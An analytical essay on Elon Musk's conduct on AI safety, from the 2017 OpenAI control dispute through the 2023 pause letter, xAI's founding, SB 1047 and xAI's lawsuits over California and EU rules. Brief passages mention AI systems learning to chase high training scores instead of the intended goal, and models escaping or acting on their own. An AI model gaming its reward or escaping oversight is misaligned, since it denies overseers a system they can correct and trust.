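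On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been ready to give up shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, to keep working with Musk. But they now saw that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but in the negotiations he had shown that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. He had also argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so leaving would no longer restrain him.

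They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also didn't understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. According to OpenAI, he had already withheld money during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries and running costs. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

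The co-founders' objection was strong. In 2016 Musk had written that no one company or person should control AI, and the new structure would have put one person in control for as long as he could keep the board small. He evidently believed that this power would be safer with him than with Hassabis or Page. However sincere he was, that belief differs from the principle he gave for founding OpenAI.

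### Tesla, the resignation and the "jackass" episode

After the for-profit plan failed, the founders tried other ways to raise money. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed at first. By 31 January he had rejected it as a threat to OpenAI's credibility and told the others they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and suggested they might do both.

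Within a day Musk had settled on Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to him that DeepMind's operating costs had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, while Google's parent company had made about $20 billion in profit. Karpathy argued that a laboratory that couldn't compete but kept publishing might be making things worse, since Google could copy its advances for free. He thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and fund its research with money from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right", but added that even then OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

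The proposal kept the founding plan's aim of having somebody other than Google in the lead, but it dropped two of the plan's safeguards, open publication and freedom from shareholders' financial demands. Karpathy argued that openly published research helped the strongest competitor, and Tesla had shareholders who expected a return. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised the shareholder problem in September, when they objected to buying a chip company through Tesla because Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

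Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI instead. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote to Musk on 31 January, adding that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race.

Musk left the board on 20 February 2018 and spoke to the staff, some 50 or 60 people. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the previous September, described the meeting at the trial. The news site Local News Matters reported his testimony that Musk said he was leaving because of a conflict of interest, as Tesla was going to speed up its AI work and hire the same engineers. According to Achiam, Musk also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was unsafe when people knew so little about it, and recalled that Musk became defensive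 and called him a "jackass".

Musk denied under oath that he had called anyone a jackass, though he said he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", Lopatto reported. At the next staff meeting, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass on it and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The trophy suggests that colleagues remembered the exchange much as Achiam did, although OpenAI's lawyers did not put it in evidence. Achiam still works at OpenAI and has held more than $10 million of its shares, so he had an interest in the outcome. He was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claims about OpenAI and safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

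Achiam said it sounded as if Musk wanted to race, and that Musk was worried about what would happen if DeepMind got to AGI first. Brockman testified that Musk planned a rival AGI project inside Tesla and meant to keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it" (*Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026)). Both men had reasons to present Musk badly, but his own emails from 2016 and 2018 support the view that he wanted to race. He wrote repeatedly about talent, money and catching Google. He did not propose a safety test, or a condition under which OpenAI should slow down, in any of the released emails.

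In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first, and help it instead. Musk, who had already left OpenAI and so was not bound by the promise, replied, "Sounds fine".

On 26 December he wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right that it would need billions. OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft between 2019 and 2023, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

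### Two accounts of the break

OpenAI says that Musk and the others agreed in 2017 on the need for a for-profit company, that he wanted to control it, and that he left when they would not let him. The board plan, the company he registered, and the notes of a September 2017 call that appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) are strong evidence for this. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller notes, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a for-profit company, and said that the nonprofit should continue to exist in some form.

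OpenAI also cites a November 2015 email in which Musk said that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. This is weaker evidence because he was objecting to a plan to pay staff partly in Y Combinator stock, but it does show that he was open to a for-profit company before OpenAI existed.

Musk says he funded a charity whose leaders later diverted it from its purpose. He told the court he had been "a fool" to give it money, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). KTVU reported that he acknowledged supporting a for-profit arm but said Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the nonprofit to enrich themselves. His ultimatum of 20 September 2017 supports his account, because he offered to keep funding OpenAI only if it remained a nonprofit. Altman's enthusiastic reply also supports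 it, as does a message Brockman sent through Zilis, telling Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

Brockman's private notes are the most damaging documents for OpenAI. In September 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed it three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that he was considering a specific demand from Musk, who wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted those terms. This context makes the notes look less like a settled plan to deceive Musk, but it doesn't undo Brockman's admission that Musk could "correctly"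 say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company.

Musk's February 2018 proposal to put OpenAI inside Tesla, a publicly traded car company, is the fact hardest to reconcile with his account of the dispute. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he argued at the trial that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it.

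He also protested little when OpenAI created the for-profit company. Altman sent him draft terms for it in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Gonzalez Rogers found that he answered neither, though after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. He kept paying for the offices until September 2020. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the limit on investors' profits, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the new company.

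## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero unless it changed dramatically. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later and GPT-4, the most capable AI model then available to the public, on 14 March 2023. Musk had no seat on OpenAI's board and no stake in it. Pastis reported that in a CNBC interview that May, Musk admitted to being "a huge idiot" about leaving.

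Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. He was also setting up his own lab at the time. Critics call this hypocrisy, but their case depends on which he did first and what the pause would have stopped.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

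The laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outsiders would audit. A system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand. Developers were also to help governments set up new regulators, track the largest collections of computing power, certify AI systems, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

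OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading ones to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute quoted this and replied, "That point is now."

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested limiting the total computation used to train a system, as a measure of its power. Under the proposed pause, companies could keep selling their existing models and doing other research. A company that had not yet reached GPT-4's level could continue as before until it did.

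The institute believed that the leading companies wanted to pause but felt they could not while their rivals kept training. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Musk had described the same problem to state governors in 2017.

### Who signed and who did not

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, whom GBH (2023) described as a Turing Award-winning AI pioneer, signed the letter. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the list eventually passed 31,000.

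Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the laboratories closest to the frontier, did not sign the letter. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) found three people from DeepMind on the list but no OpenAI employees, although Altman's name had briefly appeared. Some of the early names were false, because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added people to it. Musk's signature was real, and he has since answered questions about it under oath.

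Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. According to the institute, everyone else learned of it only when asked to sign. Musk therefore chose neither the pause's six-month length nor its GPT-4 threshold, which counts against any suggestion that he designed it to suit his new company.

Some of the people who rejected the proposal were worried about AI themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google that year to warn about the technology, thought a pause made no sense because China would do the research anyway. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that nobody gains by stopping alone. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, said the pause was "not plausibly implementable". *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) collects these responses.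 The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

None of the leading laboratories paused. When the six months ended in September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a tougher draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter may have helped bring about some of these developments, but European lawmakers were already negotiating their law when the letter came out.

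### When Musk founded xAI

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The Information, a technology news site, reports that Musk is recruiting for a rival to OpenAI |
| 9 March | Musk registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 28–29 March | The press reports the letter and Musk's signature |
| April | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 AI chips for Twitter |
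| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 16 June | Musk says he never expected anyone to agree to the pause |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 22 September | Six months since the date on the letter |

Musk began recruiting AI researchers before the pause letter. Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023) cited a report by The Information that he had approached researchers "in recent weeks", including Igor Babuschkin, who had just left DeepMind. According to Today in the Markets, people who knew Musk's plans said he had begun exploring the idea of a rival early in the year because OpenAI was advancing so fast.

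X.AI Corp. was formed as a for-profit company on 9 March 2023, according to a copy of its Nevada business registration from SilverFlume (2023), the state's business portal. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the filing named Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, as secretary, and authorised 100 million shares.

xAI was therefore incorporated 13 days before the date on the letter. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) wrote in The Verge's live coverage of the OpenAI trial that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the state record is much better evidence than a live blog. The letter also uses GPT-4 as its threshold and cites the model's technical report, both of which OpenAI released five days after xAI's incorporation.

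The timing of the chip purchase is less clear. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* repeated Business Insider's report that he had "recently" bought them, which could mean before or after the letter. According to Digital Trends, the chips cost tens of millions of dollars. They were for a project at Twitter, which was a separate company from xAI until 2025, but the two projects shared at least one person, Babuschkin. Digital Trends listed him among the recent hires that showed Musk's interest in AI, and Today in the Markets reported that he was joining the new company along with about half a dozen other engineers. Engadget dated the DeepMind hires to more than a month before the chip report, so at least some of the hiring probably came before the letter too.

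Musk did not announce the company when he signed the letter. The filing surfaced on 14 April, according to Agence France-Presse's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023), and the Financial Times reported his plans at about the same time. That week he also welcomed news that the Senate's leader was preparing to regulate AI. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023) mentioned his response alongside the reports of the new company. He launched xAI publicly on 12 July. Two days later he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz's *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (2023). xAI had no products and 12 staff, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind.

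### A sincere wish or a way to slow rivals

OpenAI made the fullest version of this accusation in its 2025 counterclaims, alleging that Musk "noisily supported" the moratorium days after quietly creating a competitor, and that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, and Musk above all, caught up. OpenAI was a rival suing Musk when it made this allegation, and the 2026 verdict did not decide it.

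OpenAI is right that a pause on training models more capable than GPT-4 would have affected it first, since no other company had released a model as capable. xAI had no model, so it could have spent the six months hiring staff, buying chips and training systems up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause.

But six months would not have been enough to catch up. By OpenAI's figures, training GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3, its predecessor from 2020. In mid-July, almost four months after the date on the letter, xAI consisted of a dozen people and a website. The letter did say "at least" six months, and companies might have needed years to agree on rules that made AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Even a short pause would have narrowed the gap a little. So xAI stood to gain from the pause, though probably much less than OpenAI implies.

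OpenAI also alleges that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from the company, citing Musk's concern as a former donor and never mentioning that Musk was building a competitor. OpenAI says Musk's side got access two weeks before he criticised the company on television in mid-May. The press had reported on xAI in mid-April, so OpenAI could have known about the new company before it handed anything over. If the rest of the allegation is true, Musk used his history as a donor to get information about a rival, but that is weak evidence of why he had signed the letter.

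Musk explained why he had signed the letter at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, according to Mollman, but he had wanted to state for the record that he thought there should be one. If that is true, he can't have been counting on the letter to hold OpenAI back. But he said it almost three months later, when it was clear that no laboratory had stopped, and it is easy to claim in hindsight that you expected a failure. The remark also makes his signature a weaker sign of commitment, since he was endorsing a restriction he thought would never take effect.

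Musk's account of why he signed has been fairly consistent since. In a deposition recorded in September 2025, he said that signing had "seemed like a good idea" and that he had wanted "to urge caution", according to TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition* (2026). He denied that he had signed because he had just incorporated a competitor. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to Lopatto and Robertson.

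That answer doesn't explain Musk's silence. People pay attention to an open letter because of who signs it, and readers would have wanted to know that Musk was starting a company that could keep working during the pause. The Information had reported the recruiting a month earlier, but Musk had not confirmed the plan.

The Future of Life Institute published its answers to questions about the letter two weeks before the Nevada filing surfaced, and did not mention Musk in them. It defended the signatories in general terms, writing that some had hedged their support and that it was fine that not all of them agreed with the letter completely. The case for a pause does not depend on Musk's motives. Bengio and Russell also supported a pause, and they had no competing company to protect.

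Musk could have shown that he was sincere about the pause by promising that xAI would train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. This would hardly have constrained xAI, which was nowhere near that level. He could also have urged other new companies to make the same promise. He is not known to have done either, which suggests that he gave the pause little thought after signing the letter, but isn't evidence that he was trying to trap OpenAI.

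Most likely, Musk did want everyone to slow down, as he had since at least 2017, but thought they wouldn't and had already decided to compete. The letter's terms allowed him to call for a slowdown and still compete. He did not break the pause he asked for, because xAI had nothing the pause would have covered. There is a much stronger case that he hid an interest in the outcome.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

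On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not propose a pause or a law. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had not signed the March letter, signed this one, as did Hinton.

Musk's name was not on the list the center released. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that the center had invited Musk to sign and hoped he would do so that week.

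Musk did not sign the statement on which his main competitors agreed, but he still appeared to believe AI was dangerous. He had already signed the March letter, whose demands went much further. At VivaTech two weeks after the statement, he warned of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" from AGI, though he thought a good outcome was more likely, and repeated his call for strong regulation. Pastis reported that when xAI launched in July, its website listed Hendrycks as an adviser.

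### The theory that a curious AI would be safe

At xAI's launch, Musk had to explain why another AI laboratory would make the world safer. Kyle Kosic, a new employee from OpenAI, repeated the familiar argument that the biggest danger was a monopoly by a couple of companies. Musk added a theory about the technology itself, telling listeners on Twitter that he wanted to build "a good AGI" whose main purpose would be to understand the universe, according to McBride and Metz.

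He had outlined the idea in April in a Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson, where he called the planned system "TruthGPT". He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. In his talks on Twitter in the week of the launch, he said that xAI's system should be "maximally curious", and that it would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. He preferred this to programming a morality into the system, saying that someone would have to choose the morality and that a system with built-in values might be turned to the opposite ones.

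Musk used "truth-seeking" to describe both a chatbot that gives accurate answers even when they offend people and a system that itself aims to find out how the universe works. He had complained for months that ChatGPT did not do the former. Prakash (2023) reported that in February he called it "concerning" that ChatGPT would not use a racial slur in a hypothetical scenario. Only the second kind of truth-seeking could protect people in the way Musk described, and a chatbot could be blunt and accurate without trying to understand the universe.

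The standard objection is that a system's knowledge does not determine its goals, a point Bostrom had made in *Superintelligence*, the book Musk recommended in 2014. A doctor and a poisoner can know the same facts about a drug. Likewise, an AI could understand people perfectly, including how much they want to live, without giving their wishes any weight.

This refutes the first version of the theory, in which accuracy alone would make an AI safe. It doesn't quite refute the second, because curiosity could be an AI's goal. Musk was proposing that goal, and the argument depends on whether developers could give it to an AI and whether people would be safe if they did.

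Nobody knew how to give a superintelligent system a lasting goal of the developer's choosing, as Sutskever and Leike had acknowledged that July. A system rewarded in training for discoveries might learn to pursue discoveries, or it might learn to pursue high scores. If xAI could have set a lasting goal, it would have solved much of the problem already, and it could have chosen a goal that mentioned human welfare directly.

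Musk assumed that if xAI did build a curious AI, it would find people interesting and so leave them alive and free. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might learn more from experimenting on people than from watching them. It might keep a few thousand people and use the rest of the planet for something else, or study simulated people instead. It might also lose interest once it had learned most of what people could teach it.

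A system trying to understand the whole universe would also have reason to want enormous telescopes, particle accelerators and computers, which take energy and materials that people need. Musk's theory works only if humanity is, and indefinitely remains, more interesting than everything the system could learn by using those resources in other ways. He gave no reason to expect that. He argued roughly that people are more interesting than bare rock, which is a much weaker claim.

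An AI that honestly reports what it is doing and why is easier to supervise, so its makers are more likely to catch a bad goal before it does harm. This is a better argument for truthfulness than Musk's, because such honesty helps people correct a system whatever it finds interesting. But honesty helps only if people are checking the system and can still change it, so xAI would need the same tests and safeguards as any other laboratory.

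## Support for California's SB 1047, and xAI's response to later AI laws

By the autumn of 2023 Musk was calling the regulator he wanted a "referee". On 13 September, two months after he launched xAI, he attended a closed forum in Washington organised by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, to prepare AI legislation. Schumer asked almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and told reporters that all of them raised their hands, according to Fortune (2023). Musk's support for regulation in general therefore did not distinguish him from the others there, who included Altman and Zuckerberg.

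Musk was less clear about what powers the referee should have. *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (Parisi, 2023) reported that he called for a federal department of AI. Outside the forum he was more cautious, saying Congress was "not yet" ready to be the referee, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*. He told Fox Business and other reporters that a group would first study the situation, then propose rules and hear industry's objections, and that the rules would become law once there was "sort of a consensus".

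Musk repeated the idea on 1 November at the British government's first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. He described an independent third party that could observe the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm" (Reuters, 2023). He worried that governments would "jump the gun" and write rules before they understood the technology (Villegas, 2023). The next day he told Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that regulation "will be annoying" but that a referee was a good thing. According to a transcript in Skeptic, he added that nobody suggests playing a sports game without a referee, and that government should be the referee for public safety.

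The referee Musk described at Bletchley could only watch and warn, not stop AI companies' work as a sports referee can stop play. In 2017 he had wanted a regulator that would start with a period of "insight" and then be able to tell every AI team to pause. By 2023 he was talking mostly about the insight period. If rules had to wait for a consensus that included industry, the companies could also decide how long that period lasted. Still, he had asked for three fairly definite things: outside observers, a way to raise the alarm and, eventually, binding rules. California's legislature soon took up SB 1047, a bill he could compare with those requests.

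### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it both took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that further trained a covered model came under the bill if that training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would stay in the law and rise with inflation.

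The bill dealt with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. This last category is close to the danger Musk had described since 2014. The bill excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

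Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, so it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and publish it with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed. The state's attorney general could request the unredacted protocol.

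Under the bill, a developer had to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Within 30 days of release, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general if a model escaped, was stolen, or began acting on its own in a way that made critical harm more likely. From 2026, the bill required an independent auditor to check compliance every year.

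Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers could report violations or dangerous models to the state without retaliation. Companies also had to give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on the company's response to each one.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue for damages or a court order. From 2026, the attorney general could also seek large fines, but only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%.

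The bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the thresholds and the rules for auditors, but companies did not need permission to train or release a model. SB 1047 was therefore weaker than the regulator Musk had proposed in 2017, but it went further than the observer he had described at Bletchley because a court could punish a company for ignoring the danger.

### What it would have meant for xAI

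xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July, according to a later court filing, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A bill signed in September 2024 would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2025, in time for the release of Grok-3.

Grok-3 would very probably have been a covered model. In the summer of 2024 xAI was installing about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, the cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, a typical rental price, those 29 days would cost about $140 million, so about a month of training at full scale would have crossed both of the bill's thresholds.

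xAI would then have needed a published protocol, recorded tests, a signed statement and an annual audit. It had not published a safety framework when Musk endorsed the bill. Moving to another state would probably not have helped, since the bill defined a developer by what it trained and not by where it was.

### The endorsement and the two sides

On 26 August 2024, two days before the final vote in the state Assembly, Musk wrote on X that, all things considered, California should probably pass SB 1047. He said this was "a tough call and will make some people upset". He added that he had advocated regulating AI, like any technology that might endanger the public, for more than 20 years, though his known public warnings then went back ten years.

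OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Five days before Musk's post, it wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was partly concerned about open-source models, because the original developer would have to take reasonable care over modified copies too. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model.

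Anthropic had criticised an earlier version of the bill. After amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its sponsors. Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI may help explain why Musk took an interest in a state bill.

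Musk's endorsement is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the pause letter, because SB 1047 would have applied to xAI's next model. The bill's main requirements, such as writing a safety protocol and hiring an auditor, would have cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so xAI would have had more work to do to comply.

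Musk may still have had a competitive motive. The rules on modified copies would have hurt Meta, which depended on open models more than xAI did. Three weeks earlier, Musk had also filed a new lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, and OpenAI's opposition to a safety bill helped his argument. But these gains were small compared with the burden of audits, a ban on risky releases and fines in the tens of millions of dollars. The bill would have been an odd way to burden his rivals, because it would have burdened xAI at least as much.

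The better reason to doubt Musk's support is that he did little beyond writing a hedged post, and there is no public record of xAI lobbying for the bill. Supporting a bill that might fail is also easier than complying with a law, though SB 1047 had a real chance of becoming one. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

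### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system even when it did something basic, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

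His first reason supports a wider law more than it supports having no law. A very large model can be dangerous even if some small ones are too, and the bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year. His second reason is a stronger objection to a law about hiring discrimination than to this one, because the first person to ask a model for help with a biological weapon will not have registered that as a high-risk use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, replied that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

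The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). The groups behind the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. One of them, AB 2013, required AI companies to describe their training data, and xAI later sued to stop it.

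### Half of Europe's code

The European Union's AI Act, unlike SB 1047, became law. On 10 July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they met the act's duties for general-purpose models such as Grok. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

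xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted its complaint that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions over-reach.

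The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of the whole code. A separate note below the list covers xAI, which accepted only part of the code. Meta is not on the list.

The act's duties apply to xAI whichever chapters of the code it signs. The Commission notes that xAI must still comply on transparency and copyright by other means. Signing the safety chapter gave xAI some legal certainty about rules it had to obey anyway, so it is weak evidence that xAI supports them. Its refusal to sign the other two chapters is more informative, because xAI gave up the same certainty to avoid committing to the code's terms.

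### The suit over training data

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources and size, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called the law modest on its face.

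xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its January motion xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement and made three constitutional arguments.

xAI first argued that AB 2013 took its property without compensation. A trade secret loses its value once disclosed, and xAI said that rivals who learned its sources would acquire the same data. For example, a company building a legal chatbot might gain an edge by using less obvious archives as well as the courts' own websites. xAI also said that ordinary users care how well a model performs and have no use for details of its datasets. Second, it argued that making a company publish such information is compelled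 speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Finally, it called the law too vague, since AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a high-level summary must be.

The point about trade secrets has some merit. SB 1047 would have let companies redact trade secrets before publishing their protocols, while AB 2013 exempts only certain security, aviation and national-security systems. But a general description of data sources may reveal very little, and AB 2013 also makes xAI's competitors describe theirs. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group on California's side, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working to comply. xAI had posted a limited disclosure as a precaution, which it said gave away no secrets, but it feared that California would demand more.

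Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, a date that PPC Land (2026) gives. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). This was a ruling about whether xAI was likely to win, and the case continues. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing in May that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity" (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

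Musk's companies were making arguments of this kind before he endorsed SB 1047. In 2023, X sued Bonta over another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled for X nine days after Musk's post about SB 1047, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (*X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024). The suit over AB 2013 is therefore not evidence that Musk turned against disclosure rules after becoming a bigger AI developer.

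### The suit over discrimination

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which AI systems treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers had to take care to prevent discrimination and disclose information about their systems. After a delay, the law was to take effect in June 2026.

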